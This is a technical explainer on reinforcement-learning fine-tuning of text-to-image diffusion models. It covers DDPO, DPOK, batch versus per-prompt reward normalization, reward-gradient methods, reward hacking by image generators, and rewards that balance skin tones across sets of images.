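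In each round, Black and colleagues generated 256 images and made four updates, each with a quarter of the images. This did slightly better than plain REINFORCE, which made one update with the whole batch. They attribute the advantage to the extra updates.

### Why the clip range is so small

DDPO and DPOK both used a clip range of 0.0001, whereas the default in verl, a software library for training language models with reinforcement learning, is 0.2. Black and colleagues say they needed a very small range compared with standard reinforcement learning tasks, but they don't give a reason.

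Part of the explanation is probably how the software calculates the ratio. Hugging Face's *modeling_sd_base.py*, a widely available implementation of the DDPO sampler, takes the mean of the log-probabilities over all the numbers in the compressed image, whereas the true log-probability of a step is their sum. For a 512-pixel Stable Diffusion image, taking the mean divides the logarithm of the ratio by 16,384.

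If every number shifted like the one in the example, the averaged ratio would be 1.10, but the true ratio would be exp(0.095 × 16,384), or about e¹⁵⁵⁶. An averaged ratio of 1.0001 corresponds to a true ratio of 1.0001¹⁶³⁸⁴, or about 5.1, so a clip range of 0.0001 lets the probability of a whole denoising step rise about fivefold before clipping begins. A range of 0.2 on the same averaged scale would have almost no effect, because the true ratio could reach about 10¹²⁹⁷ before clipping began.

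According to Hugging Face's *Denoising Diffusion Policy Optimization*, a guide to the same software, the implementation draws heavily on Black's code. But the group's published experiments ran on an earlier version written for different hardware, so the averaging is a likely but unconfirmed explanation for their setting. Either way, copying a clip range from one program to another is unsafe without checking whether the second program averages or sums.

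### Why the sampler must be random

Policy gradients can't train a deterministic sampler, such as the one flow-matching models usually use. Each denoising step has only one possible outcome, so training can't make some outcomes more likely than others. The starting noise is random, but its probability doesn't depend on the network's weights.

The formula for DDIM, the sampler in Hugging Face's code, shows where this goes wrong. A setting called η controls how much fresh noise it adds:

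σₜ = η · √[(1 − aₜ₋₁) / (1 − aₜ)] · √[1 − aₜ / aₜ₋₁]

Here aₜ is the same value as in the noising formula, and t − 1 means the next step the sampler uses. With η = 0, the standard deviation is 0, so calculating the log-probability involves dividing by zero. The Hugging Face function sets η to 0 by default, so a trainer has to choose a higher value. With η = 1, DDIM adds as much noise as the original diffusion sampler.

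Developers often train with the random sampler and then generate images for users with the deterministic one. In theory, both samplers produce the same distribution of images from a base model. Training on rewards removes that guarantee, because the reward depends only on the finished image and does not constrain the noisy ones in between.

Sheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF*, measured the resulting gap. They trained with DDPO at three noise levels, using ImageReward as the reward, and scored images from both samplers. The base model scored 0.32.

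| Noise level η in training | ImageReward, random sampler | ImageReward, deterministic sampler |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| 1.2 | 1.03 | 0.92 |
| 1.5 | 0.91 | 0.77 |

The deterministic sampler kept roughly three quarters or more of the improvement in each case. Slightly more noise than usual gave the best scores here, perhaps because it let the model try a wider range of images. The advantage was much smaller when the group trained on PickScore, another preference model. The group's mathematical analysis gives a reason not to add too much noise, since for general networks its upper bound on the gap between the two samplers grows with the square of η once η exceeds 1.

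### DDPO

Black and colleagues trained only the denoising network of Stable Diffusion 1.4, leaving the text encoder and autoencoder unchanged. Two of their four rewards were based on JPEG file size, one favouring small files and the other large ones, with prompts naming 398 kinds of animal. The third was the score from LAION's aesthetic predictor for pictures of 45 common animals.

The fourth reward measured how well the image matched the prompt. The prompts combined the 45 animals with three activities: riding a bike, playing chess and washing dishes. LLaVA generated a description of each image, and a text-comparison program scored how much of the prompt's meaning the description covered. This required no new human labels.

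On file size and aesthetics, DDPO reached higher rewards than two versions of reward-weighted regression for the same number of scored images. The comparison was not quite even, because DDPO generated fresh images after every 256, while the regression methods used batches of 10,000. Sampling more often, in smaller batches, helped up to a point, but regression never caught up with DDPO, so fresh data alone doesn't explain the difference.

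The model learned to make small files by removing backgrounds and smoothing what was left. To make large files, it added sharp edges and fine-grained noise. Training on the aesthetic score turned photographs into drawings, many of them minimalist and black and white. This last result is weaker evidence of what the aesthetic predictor favors than it seems, because Black and colleagues later acknowledged in a footnote to their plain-language account that the aesthetic model they had used wasn't quite correct.

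Images also followed the prompts much better after training on LLaVA's descriptions. The base model never successfully produced "a dolphin riding a bike", so training on that prompt alone would probably have failed because there would have been no successful image to reward. The trained model improved on such prompts by applying what it had learned from easier combinations. This partly answers the objection that reinforcement learning can't teach a model to produce an image it never produces at first, at least where the model can learn from related prompts.

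Nearly all these images also became more like cartoons, although the reward wasn't designed to encourage this. Black and colleagues suggest that animals doing human activities appear mostly as cartoons in the web data, so drawing a cartoon was the easiest way for the model to satisfy the prompt. If so, training on a reward can improve one quality of the images by making the model rely more on an implicit bias. They also suggest that LLaVA may recognize cartoons more easily, and we can't distinguish the two explanations with this experiment.

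The effects carried over to new prompts. A model trained for aesthetics on 45 animals did very well on 38 others and somewhat less well on 50 everyday objects, such as toasters and chairs. The model trained on three activities also improved at drawing animals taking an exam. These results are encouraging for such a small set of prompts, but users' requests are far more varied.

DDPO's main weakness was reward hacking. In every task, training eventually destroyed the meaningful content of the images. For example, a model rewarded for large files ended up producing pure noise. DDPO had no built-in way to prevent this, so the researchers looked through the saved versions of each model by hand and picked the last one before the images deteriorated.

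### DPOK

Fan and colleagues added a term to the objective to keep the trained model close to the base model. They wanted to penalize the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, between the two models' distributions of images. But as before, nobody can compute the probability of a finished image.

They proved that the divergence between the final images is never larger than the sum of the divergences at the individual steps. Two models can take different routes and still arrive at the same images, so comparing the steps can overstate the difference but not understate it. For Gaussian steps with equal standard deviations, each term is simple to compute:

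KL = ‖μ_θ − μ_base‖² / (2σₜ²)

If the means are 0.51 and 0.50 and the standard deviation is 0.1, the divergence is 0.01² / (2 × 0.01) = 0.005. DPOK minimizes

average of −α · r(x₀, c) + β · Σₜ KLₜ

with α = 10 and β = 0.01 in the main experiments. To save computation, Fan and colleagues left out one part of the exact gradient, which accounts for how a change at one step affects the penalties at later steps. They report that the simpler version worked well in practice.

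The group fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with ImageReward as the reward, training a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. Their main experiments used a separate model for each of four prompts: a green rabbit, a cat with a dog, four wolves in a park, and a dog on the moon. Each model trained on 20,000 of its own images. For comparison, they fine-tuned other models on 20,000 images from the original model, weighted by reward and with a similar penalty.

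DPOK reached higher ImageReward scores than this supervised training on all four prompts. Eight people compared sets of images from the two methods and on average preferred DPOK's for both image quality and fit to the prompt. Supervised training often produced garish colours. DPOK without its penalty could also produce them, as well as unnatural shapes, although the group tested this only on the green rabbit prompt.

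One experiment corrected a bias from web data. Given the prompt "Four roses", the base model tended to draw whiskey, because Four Roses is also a brand of bourbon. After DPOK training on that prompt, the model drew flowers, and the average ImageReward score rose from −0.52 to 1.12. However, somebody had to notice the fault and train on the exact phrase. Training also favored the meaning that the reward model scored higher, so a user who wanted the whiskey would be worse off.

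It is less clear whether the penalty is necessary. Black and colleagues trained a single DDPO model on the same four subjects, without a penalty, and scored higher than DPOK's published results on all of them. The two systems also differed in their training settings and in the number of prompts per model, so the comparison can't establish that the penalty makes no difference to final performance, although Gupta and colleagues cite Black's work as showing this. DDPO's aesthetic score for the four wolves had also begun to fall within 25,000 scored images, while the model was still training on ImageReward. This mild decline is the kind of damage that DPOK's penalty was meant to limit.

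Fan and colleagues trained each DPOK model on one prompt in their main experiments, which is how Zhang and colleagues describe the method. Fan and colleagues also trained on sets of 104 and 183 prompts. The average ImageReward score rose from 0.22 to 0.55 on the 104-prompt set and from 0.13 to 0.58 on the 183-prompt set, and aesthetic scores rose very slightly. These runs used 50,000 generated images, a weaker penalty and the learned baseline. Fan and colleagues say that training on multiple prompts took longer and required more tuning and engineering, and they left more efficient training on a broader range of prompts to future work.

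## What did it take to go from hundreds of prompts to millions?

DDPO keeps running averages for each prompt, which works for a few hundred prompts, but most real requests appear only once in their exact wording. In January 2024, Zhang and colleagues reported that much the same algorithm could train on 1.5 million prompts. They changed how it calculates the advantage and mixed in the model's original training loss. Their base model, Stable Diffusion 2, is now several generations old and their scores are outdated, but later methods face the same two problems that these changes addressed.

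### The preference experiment

Zhang and colleagues used ImageReward as the reward model and took their prompts from DiffusionDB, a public collection of prompts written by real users. They set 2,000 of them aside for testing. ImageReward's training data also used DiffusionDB prompts, so the model was scoring images for the kind of prompt it had been trained on.

Each training iteration had four stages:

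1. The model generated 16 × 128 = 2,048 images, using 50 denoising steps for each.
2. ImageReward scored the images, and the program turned the scores into advantages.
3. The program picked 5 of the 50 denoising steps at random. For each of the five, it made one clipped policy-gradient update using all 2,048 images.
4. The program made a further update on real images and captions, using the ordinary denoising loss.

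The full policy gradient sums a term for every denoising step. An estimate from five randomly chosen steps points in the same direction on average and takes a tenth of the training computation, but it is noisier. The clip range was 0.0001, as in DDPO.

The average reward levelled off after about 1,000 iterations. By then the model had generated about 2 million images and gone through 5,000 policy updates. This took 12.1 hours on 128 A100 graphics processors, or roughly 1,550 processor-hours.

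It is unclear how many of the prompts the model saw in training, because Zhang and colleagues don't specify how many different prompts the 2,048 images in each iteration came from. In their separate experiment on skin tones, they generated 16 images for each of 128 prompts. If the preference run also used 16 images per prompt, its 1,000 iterations covered at most 128,000 prompts, less than a tenth of the set. With one image per prompt, the run would have gone through the whole set about 1.4 times.

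### Normalizing rewards across the batch

Instead of running averages for each prompt, Zhang and colleagues used the statistics of the current batch:

A = (r − μ) / √(σ² + δ)

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of all the rewards in the batch, and δ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The formula uses no record of earlier prompts, so it works even for a prompt that is new to the model.

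The drawback is that the advantage now depends on the prompt's difficulty as well as the image's quality. Suppose a batch contains two images for an easy prompt, scoring 0.9 and 1.1, and two for a hard prompt, scoring −1.1 and −0.9. The batch mean is 0 and the standard deviation is about 1.005.

| Image | Reward | Advantage, normalized across the batch | Advantage, normalized within the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
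| Easy prompt, worse image | 0.9 | 0.90 | −1 |
| Easy prompt, better image | 1.1 | 1.09 | 1 |
| Hard prompt, worse image | −1.1 | −1.09 | −1 |
| Hard prompt, better image | −0.9 | −0.90 | 1 |

Batch normalization gives the worse image for the easy prompt a positive advantage, so the update makes similar images more likely, and it gives the better image for the hard prompt a negative advantage, which makes similar images less likely. In this example, 99% of the variance in the rewards comes from the difference between the prompts. The remaining 1% comes from the difference between images of the same prompt, which is the part the model can learn from.

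These errors don't push training in the wrong direction on average. Raising the probability of one image for a prompt lowers the probability of others, so over many draws the two updates for the easy prompt mostly cancel, and what remains favours the better image. But a large prompt set provides few draws per prompt, so the errors have to cancel across different prompts, which takes big batches or small updates.

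Normalizing within each prompt removes the problem. As in LOOP, the trainer compares a group of images made for the same prompt. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale*, give the version that most recent methods use:

A = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

This needs no history either, but it covers fewer prompts with the same number of images. A batch of 2,048 images can cover 2,048 prompts once or 128 prompts 16 times. Dividing by the group's standard deviation can also make noise in the reward model count as much as a real difference in quality. In a group of two images, the advantages are 1 and −1 whether the scores differ by 0.2 or by 0.002. Ye and colleagues concede that this widely used formula lacks a firm theoretical basis.

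### Mixing in the original training loss

Zhang and colleagues' other change was meant to stop the model from over-optimizing the reward. Their training raises

J(θ) − β · L_pre(θ)

where J is the clipped reward objective, L_pre is the denoising loss on real images, and β sets the balance between them. (The paper prints a plus sign, but training has to raise J and lower L_pre.) The real images were 12 million pictures from LAION-5B that its aesthetic predictor had scored above 6.

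When the group removed L_pre, the model became more prone to grainy artifacts and its images looked less realistic. They show this with sample images, including a portrait of a "PR person", but give no scores, so we don't know the size of the effect.

Because LAION is web data, the loss L_pre probably also pulls the model back towards the web's patterns, including the ones that reinforcement learning is supposed to correct. This is an inference, since Zhang and colleagues don't discuss the effect and didn't measure how L_pre affected bias.

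A theorem by Ye and colleagues supports the inference. They combined a reward with the denoising loss in a similar way and proved that the best possible model generates images with probability

p(x₀ | c) ∝ p_data(x₀ | c) · exp(r(x₀, c) / β)

The best model reproduces the training data, reweighted by the reward. If nine in ten coffee cups in the data appear from above and the reward doesn't depend on camera angle, the best model still draws nine in ten from above. For an even split, the reward for the rarer view would have to be higher by β · ln 9, or about 2.2β. The theorem applies to a transformed reward that Zhang and colleagues didn't use, so it doesn't describe their model exactly.

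DPOK's penalty doesn't avoid web data either, because it keeps the trained model close to a base model that learned from LAION. Ye and colleagues argue that such a penalty is also less reliable. It compares the two models on images the trained model generates, and the base model's predictions are a poor guide once those images drift far from its training data. In one run with a strong penalty, the measured divergence stayed level while the generated videos developed noisy textures.

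Other results on the KL penalty are mixed. *GARDO* (2025) reports that the penalty reduced reward hacking but slowed learning considerably. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026), runs with and without a penalty showed similar hacking once they reached similar rewards, which suggests the penalty mostly delays the problem. The right strength also varies between models. According to *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024), a strength of 10 gave high-quality images with the larger SDXL model, but Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at that value and did best at 0.1.

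Ye and colleagues also tested the denoising loss directly, training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to draw legible text. Accuracy rose from 0.57 to 0.82 with their method, and to 0.85 with Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO, two recent reinforcement learning methods that don't use the loss. But human voters preferred the images from their method, by a net margin of 22 percentage points over Flow-GRPO and 53 over DanceGRPO, which both tended to simplify the picture around large, central lettering. In this experiment, the base model generated the images for the denoising loss. Trainers can therefore get the stabilizing effect without new web images, although the base model's own biases would still be in the data.

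### Methods that differentiate the reward

Zhang and colleagues compared their model with four others trained on the same prompts with the same reward. Two were trained with reward-gradient methods. A policy gradient uses only an image's score, but because ImageReward is a neural network, it is also possible to calculate how the score would change if each pixel became slightly lighter or darker. A reward-gradient method passes this information back through the image decoder and the denoising network to update the weights.

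ReFL, which Xu and colleagues introduced together with ImageReward, runs the sampler normally until a randomly chosen step near the end. It then skips the remaining steps and estimates the finished image directly from the network's noise prediction:

x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − aₜ) · ε_θ) / √aₜ

ImageReward scores the estimate, and the gradient flows back through that single prediction. This works only late in sampling, because an estimate from an early step would be blurry. In Zhang and colleagues' version, the sampler had a 40-step schedule and stopped during the last ten steps. Training also applied the ordinary denoising loss to some of the same LAION images.

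Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) introduced DRaFT in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*. It scores the finished image and sends the gradient back through the sampling steps that produced it. Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* that going back through all 50 steps takes about a terabyte of memory for a single image. They halved this by training a small set of added weights instead of the whole network, then cut it to 15 gigabytes by discarding most intermediate results and recomputing them when needed.

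Clark and colleagues found that, besides the memory problem, gradients grew explosively as they passed through more steps. Using only the last step gave the most improvement for a given amount of computation. Their most efficient version, DRaFT-LV, adds a little noise to the finished image several times, denoises each copy in one step and combines the reward gradients. This learned about twice as fast as using the last step alone. The gradient passes through only one step, but all 50 steps share the weights it changes, so the whole sampling process changes.

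Prabhudesai and colleagues reached a different conclusion about how many steps the gradient should go back through. When they sent it through the whole chain, the model collapsed within two passes through the training data and drew the same image for every prompt. Their method, AlignProp, instead sends it back through a random number of steps between 0 and 50. With HPSv2, a newer version of HPS, as the reward, AlignProp reached an average score of 3.30, compared with 3.14 for ten steps and 2.91 for one. They argue that early steps settle a picture's content and late steps its fine detail, so a gradient that reaches only the last steps may neglect the content. The two groups used different training settings, which may explain the disagreement.

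Reward-gradient methods had reached large prompt sets before Zhang and colleagues did. Clark and colleagues trained on hundreds of thousands of prompts. Their approach also raised the aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than DDPO on the 45 animal prompts. But it requires a differentiable reward. To train for small JPEG files, for example, Clark and colleagues first had to rewrite the compression program in differentiable form.

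### Methods that select or weight images

The other two methods in the comparison use the ordinary denoising loss on generated images. RAFT generates many images with the current model, trains it on those with the highest rewards, then repeats with the updated model. Zhang and colleagues kept one image in 24. Because each round trains the model only on its own highest-reward images, the variety of its output can shrink quickly.

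Fan and colleagues compared DPOK with reward-weighted training, which takes all its images from the original model and weights them by reward. Zhang and colleagues rescaled the rewards to run from 0 to 1, so the worst image had no weight and the best had full weight. Using only the original model's images protects the updated model from getting steadily worse by training on its own worsening output, but it also limits how far the model can improve. Weighting by reward is still in use. *Advantage Weighted Matching*, a recent method, gives more weight to high-scoring final images and less to low-scoring ones, without treating each denoising step as a separate decision.

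### Scores and human votes

Zhang and colleagues tested all the models on DiffusionDB prompts and on PartiPrompts, a benchmark of more than 1,600 difficult prompts that they did not use in training. They trained each method until its reward stopped rising, except RAFT, which diverged. Hired raters then compared pairs of images, and the last column ranks the trained models by the raters' votes.

| Model | Training time (hours) | ImageReward, DiffusionDB | Aesthetic, DiffusionDB | ImageReward, PartiPrompts | Aesthetic, PartiPrompts | Rank with raters |
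|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | – | 0.082 | 5.907 | 0.256 | 5.373 | – |
| Stable Diffusion 2 (base) | – | 0.170 | 5.783 | 0.414 | 5.269 | – |
| Reinforcement learning | 12.1 | 0.845 | 5.918 | 0.731 | 5.477 | 1 |
| Reward-weighted | 33.8 | 0.438 | 5.821 | 0.624 | 5.363 | 2 |
| DRaFT | 8.4 | 0.818 | 5.645 | 0.632 | 5.279 | 3 |
| ReFL | 6.9 | 1.290 | 5.845 | 0.832 | 5.402 | 4 |
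| RAFT | 5.5 (diverged) | 0.338 | 5.881 | 0.504 | 5.413 | 5 |

Reinforcement learning raised ImageReward scores on both sets of prompts, so the improvement carried over to prompts unlike those in training. The gain in aesthetic score was small, and on DiffusionDB the trained model scored only 0.011 higher than Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older model with no reward training.

Reinforcement learning took 1,000 iterations and DRaFT took about 4,000, which the group presents as evidence against the belief that reinforcement learning is slow. But DRaFT's memory needs limited it to 3 images per processor, or 384 per iteration. It therefore used about 1.5 million images, compared with 2 million for reinforcement learning, and it finished sooner. The results show that reinforcement learning was feasible at this scale, but not that it was faster than using the reward's gradient.

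The human evaluation used 300 prompts from DiffusionDB and 100 from PartiPrompts. For each prompt, the trained model and the base model started from the same random noise, and five people said which image they preferred. Zhang and colleagues report that people chose the trained model's image 80.3% of the time. With this many prompts, chance could shift the figure by a few percentage points, so the large preference for the trained model is well established.

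The raters' preferences depended partly on their guidelines, under which realism and beauty usually mattered more than a close match to the prompt. The guidelines also drew on documents Xu and colleagues wrote for ImageReward's annotators. The human test therefore matched the reward more closely than a test with ordinary users would have, and the 80.3% figure may overstate how much those users would prefer the new images. On its project page, the group describes the trained model's images as having finer details, vivid colours and high contrast, which not every request calls for.

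### Do reward gradients cause reward hacking?

Ranking the methods by ImageReward alone would have produced a different winner from the one raters chose. ReFL averaged 1.290 on DiffusionDB, compared with 0.845 for reinforcement learning, but raters put it fourth of five. Reward-weighted training averaged only 0.438 and came second.

Zhang and colleagues explain this as reward hacking. As ReFL trains, its images gain detail until they fill with fine-grained noise, while their ImageReward score keeps rising. ReFL's lead over reinforcement learning was also smaller on PartiPrompts (0.101) than on DiffusionDB (0.445). Together with the votes, these results make a good case that ReFL exploited flaws in the reward model.

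They also suggest that reward-gradient methods in general are more prone to hacking, because the gradient points directly toward the reward model's weaknesses. DRaFT's results give this some support. Its ImageReward score of 0.818 was almost the same as reinforcement learning's, but its aesthetic score fell below the base model's and raters liked it less. However, Zhang and colleagues trained DRaFT without the denoising loss, with smaller batches and only a small set of added weights. Any of these differences could have made its images worse. ReFL was trained with the denoising loss, but it ended at a much higher reward, and raters might have liked a version stopped at 0.845 better.

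A different comparison, however, showed that human judges can prefer a reward-gradient method to reinforcement learning. Prabhudesai and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with AlignProp, which uses reward gradients, and with DDPO, which uses reinforcement learning. Both used HPSv2 as the reward. In 500 responses per question, people preferred AlignProp's images 82.4% of the time for quality and 63.6% for fit to the prompt. DDPO was also far behind on the reward, so it may have learned too little. It needed about 23 hours to reach a score that AlignProp reached in 48 minutes.

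Reward hacking also occurs in methods that never differentiate the reward. *GARDO* describes it in DiffusionNFT, which scored worse on several quality measures it hadn't been trained on. Ye and colleagues found that people preferred the base model's videos to those from DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO after long training. A plausible reading of all this evidence is that hacking depends mainly on how strongly training optimizes an imperfect reward, and that gradients allow stronger optimization in less time. Clark and colleagues saw DRaFT collapse to near-identical images on the aesthetic reward, but they consider the speed useful because it reveals a reward model's flaws early enough to fix them.

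### Why DDPO failed on a large prompt set

A few weeks after Zhang and colleagues published their results, Deng, Wang and colleagues reported in *PRDP* (2024) that existing reinforcement learning methods failed on large prompt sets. DDPO had worked well with 45 prompts, but when they used it to train Stable Diffusion 1.4 on more than 100,000, the images became irrelevant to the prompts or turned into meaningless noise. On unseen prompts for photographs, the HPSv2 score fell from 0.275 for the base model to 0.209.

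An appendix to *PRDP* attributes the failure to normalization. Each iteration used 512 prompts, so in 1,000 iterations a given prompt came up about five times, too few for DDPO to estimate that prompt's average reward. DDPO used the average of the whole batch instead. To test this explanation, the researchers turned off per-prompt normalization in the 45-prompt setting, and training became unstable there too. This is good evidence that the problem with easy and hard prompts in the worked example above can ruin a real training run.

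Their own method, which also goes by the name PRDP, avoids estimating an average at all. It starts from the usual objective of a high reward with a KL penalty of strength β. For the best possible model under this objective, every path from noise to image satisfies

log [p_best(path | c) / p_base(path | c)] = r(x₀, c) / β − log Z(c)

Here Z(c) is a sum over all possible paths for the prompt, which nobody can compute. But it is the same for every image of that prompt, so it cancels when we subtract the equation for image b from the equation for image a:

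log [p_best(a) / p_base(a)] − log [p_best(b) / p_base(b)] = (r_a − r_b) / β

PRDP generates several images per prompt and trains the model to make the left side match the right by minimizing the squared error between them. In the worked example, the easy pair and the hard pair both have a reward difference of 0.2, so they give the model the same target regardless of the prompt's difficulty. PRDP also clips the change at each denoising step, much as DDPO does. Without clipping, training was unstable even on 45 prompts.

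On the large prompt set, PRDP raised the HPSv2 score for unseen photograph prompts to 0.316 and improved on the base model in every other test. On 45 prompts, it scored only slightly higher than DDPO (0.347 against 0.340), so its advantage comes mainly from remaining stable when trained on many prompts.

Deng and colleagues call PRDP the first method to train stably on more than 100,000 prompts without differentiating the reward. Zhang and colleagues had reported a stable run on a larger set shortly before, and with the very kind of normalization that Deng and colleagues blame for DDPO's failure. The two setups differed in several ways:

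| | Zhang and colleagues | DDPO, as run by Deng and colleagues | PRDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Stable Diffusion 2 | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 1.4 |
| Reward | ImageReward | HPSv2 or PickScore | HPSv2 or PickScore |
| Size of prompt set | 1.5 million | Over 100,000 | Over 100,000 |
| Images per iteration | 2,048 | 512 | 512 |
| Comparison | With the batch average | Mostly with the batch average | Between images of one prompt |
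| Restraint on drift | Denoising loss on LAION images | None beyond clipping | KL penalty |
| Result | Stable | Unstable | Stable |

Deng and colleagues credit the denoising loss for the stability of Zhang and colleagues' method. The loss may be part of the answer, but when Zhang and colleagues removed it, they reported grainy and less realistic pictures, a milder failure than meaningless noise. Their batches were also four times as large, which roughly halves the random error in each update and gives the mistakes from batch normalization more chance to cancel. Neither group ran the other's method, so we can't separate the effect of the loss from the effects of batch size, base model or reward.

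## Can a reward correct skewed skin tones, and towards what target?

The rewards described so far score each image on its own. This works for attractiveness and fit to the prompt, which can be judged from a single image. But skin-tone bias appears only across many images, such as when nearly all portraits of dentists show people with light skin.

A reward that scores each image separately cannot correct skewed skin tones on its own. Suppose a model draws people in four skin tones with shares p₁ to p₄, and each image gets a fixed reward, r₁ to r₄, according to its tone. The average reward is p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + p₃r₃ + p₄r₄, which is highest when every image has the tone with the largest reward. If all four rewards are equal, the average is the same for any shares, so the reward does not push training to change them. A penalty for departing from the base model could stop training at a balanced mix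 before one tone takes over, but the trainer would need different rewards for each prompt, because the base model's skew varies from prompt to prompt.

### Scoring a set of images

Zhang and colleagues therefore score a whole set. The model generates 16 images for each prompt, and a classifier sorts them into four skin-tone classes, from dark to light. The statistical parity score measures how far the shares of the four classes are from equal:

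S = √[(p₁ − ¼)² + (p₂ − ¼)² + (p₃ − ¼)² + (p₄ − ¼)²]

The reward is −S, and all 16 images receive it.

Suppose the counts are 12, 2, 1 and 1. The shares are 0.75, 0.125, 0.0625 and 0.0625, which differ from 0.25 by 0.5, −0.125, −0.1875 and −0.1875. The squares of these differences add up to 0.336, and S is the square root of that sum, 0.58. Stable Diffusion 2, the base model, averaged a similar 0.556 on prompts for occupations. S ranges from 0, when each class has 4 images, to a worst case of 0.87, when all 16 are in one class.

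A perfectly balanced generator would seldom score 0. If every image has an equal chance of showing each tone, a set of 16 splits evenly into 4, 4, 4 and 4 only about once in 68 sets. The share of one tone in a set has a variance of 0.25 × 0.75 / 16, or about 0.012. The four variances add up to 0.047, and the square root of that is 0.22. The plain average of S is slightly lower, at about 0.20. Training can't get the average much below this, because the model generates each image without any information about the other 15.

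### One reward for 16 images

The shared reward makes it hard to tell which images contributed to it. In the set with counts of 12, 2, 1 and 1, replacing one image of the most common tone with one of the two rarest would lower S from 0.58 to 0.51. That change of 0.07 is smaller than the chance variation between sets, which has a standard deviation of about 0.12 if the model's true shares match those counts.

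The update makes all 16 images in a set more likely if the set scores well, including those with the most common skin tone, and less likely if it scores badly, including the few with rarer tones. These errors cancel over many sets because rarer tones appear more often in the sets that score well. The noise therefore slows learning but doesn't push it in the wrong direction on average.

The shared reward also rules out the usual way of calculating advantages. Methods such as LOOP compare images made for the same prompt, but here those images all have the same reward, so every advantage would be 0. Normalizing across the batch can cause problems with other rewards, but it works here because it compares each prompt's set of images with the sets for the other 127 prompts in the same iteration.

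### What the training achieved

To get training prompts, Zhang and colleagues collected 240 million images of people from Pinterest and captioned them with BLIP. They removed captions containing words for race or ethnicity, such as "African" or "Asian", and trained on the remaining captions without the images. At 128 captions per iteration, training would have used a tiny fraction of the collection.

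They tested the result on 100 occupations, with prompts such as "a portrait of a police officer", and on 200 prompts from HRS-Bench, a benchmark for image generators, that describe people with random objects. Lower scores are better:

| Model | Parity score, occupations | Parity score, HRS-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.575 | 0.578 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 (base) | 0.556 | 0.576 |
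| Reward-weighted | 0.562 | 0.527 |
| RAFT | 0.464 | 0.527 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.453 | 0.498 |

Reinforcement learning lowered the score by 19% on occupation prompts and 14% on HRS-Bench. Neither set resembled the training captions, so the improvement generalized beyond them. RAFT did almost as well on occupations, but its pictures became oversaturated and less realistic.

Much of the skew remained after training. Different shares can produce the same score, but if one tone dominates and the other three divide the rest equally, a score of 0.556 means the dominant tone has 73% of the images, and 0.453 means it has 64%. In an even split, each tone would have 25%. If the tests also used sets of 16, the lowest realistic average score was about 0.20, and training closed 29% of the gap between the starting score and 0.20 on occupations and 21% on HRS-Bench.

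The noisy reward and the pull of the denoising loss on LAION images may both have limited progress. We also can't tell from the averages whether the model learned to balance skin tones within each prompt or just to draw darker skin more often. A general shift towards darker skin would help with dentists and judges, but it would worsen the skew for prompts such as "a poor person", where Bianchi and colleagues had found mostly dark skin in an earlier Stable Diffusion model.

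Hired raters also compared sets of six images from different models and chose the set with more varied skin tones. Their guidelines said that portraits of a police officer should show a balance of light and dark skin. The comparison tests whether people can see the change that the classifier measures, but not whether they think an even balance is the right goal.

### Giving each image its own credit

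Later work with reinforcement learning has mostly tried to replace the single reward shared by a whole set of images. Miao, Wang and colleagues (2024) warn in *Training Diffusion Models Towards Diverse Image Generation with Reinforcement Learning* that such a reward can make training unstable. They score the set with and without each image and use the difference as that image's reward.

Their set score compares the generated images with about 50 reference photographs, using numerical features that CLIP extracts, rather than counting classes. The trainer sets the target by choosing the photographs, for example 25 of people with glasses and 25 of people without.

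Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *HoloFair*, use a simpler rule in their method, Fair-GRPO. If N images include N_k of class k, an image of that class earns

log[(N − N_k) / N_k]

minus the average of this quantity over all the classes. The reward is positive for rare classes and negative for common ones, and it is 0 for every image when the counts are equal.

The table applies these rules to the set with counts of 12, 2, 1 and 1. The middle column uses the parity score in place of Miao and colleagues' comparison with photographs.

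| Images | Shared reward | Set score with the image minus set score without it | Fair-GRPO reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the 12 | −0.58 | −0.019 | −2.66 |
| Each of the 2 | −0.58 | +0.055 | +0.38 |
| Each of the 2 single images | −0.58 | +0.062 | +1.14 |

Both alternatives separate the common tone from the rarer ones within a single set, so training no longer relies on random variation averaging out over many sets.

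Miao and colleagues tested their method on Stable Diffusion with one prompt, "a headshot of a person", and tuned the model for one attribute at a time. They used KL divergence to measure how far the images were from an even split. For pale skin, the base model's divergence was 0.308, which corresponds to a split of about 87 to 13. After training, it was 0.001 or less. A perfectly even generator would average about 0.0025 by chance on the 200 images they used, so any remaining skew was too small to measure. But balancing the one prompt used in training is much easier than balancing prompts the model has never trained on.

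Chen and colleagues trained models on 10,000 neutral prompts and rewarded balance in gender, age and race together. Their fairness score, which runs from 0 to 1, combines how evenly the groups appear for neutral prompts and for loaded ones, such as "a professional person". The score rose from 0.521 to 0.677 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and from 0.655 to 0.788 for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

Loaded prompts changed the ranking of the eight models that the group audited. SDXL was the most balanced on neutral prompts such as "a photo of a person" (0.82) but among the worst on loaded ones (0.29).

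The steady rise in Fair-GRPO's fairness score is weaker evidence that it avoided reward hacking than Chen and colleagues suggest, because the same classifier supplied both the training reward and the test score. Both would also have risen if the model had learned to fool the classifier.

Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026) present MultiMaxPO in *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation*. The method scores every image in a set on every category, takes the best score for each category, and adds these up. The first strong example of a missing category therefore raises the total much more than a second example of one already covered. They tested the method with two additional evaluators that were not used in training.

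If each image belongs clearly to one category, the expected score of a set of k images is the expected number of categories that appear in it:

Σ [1 − (1 − q_d)ᵏ]

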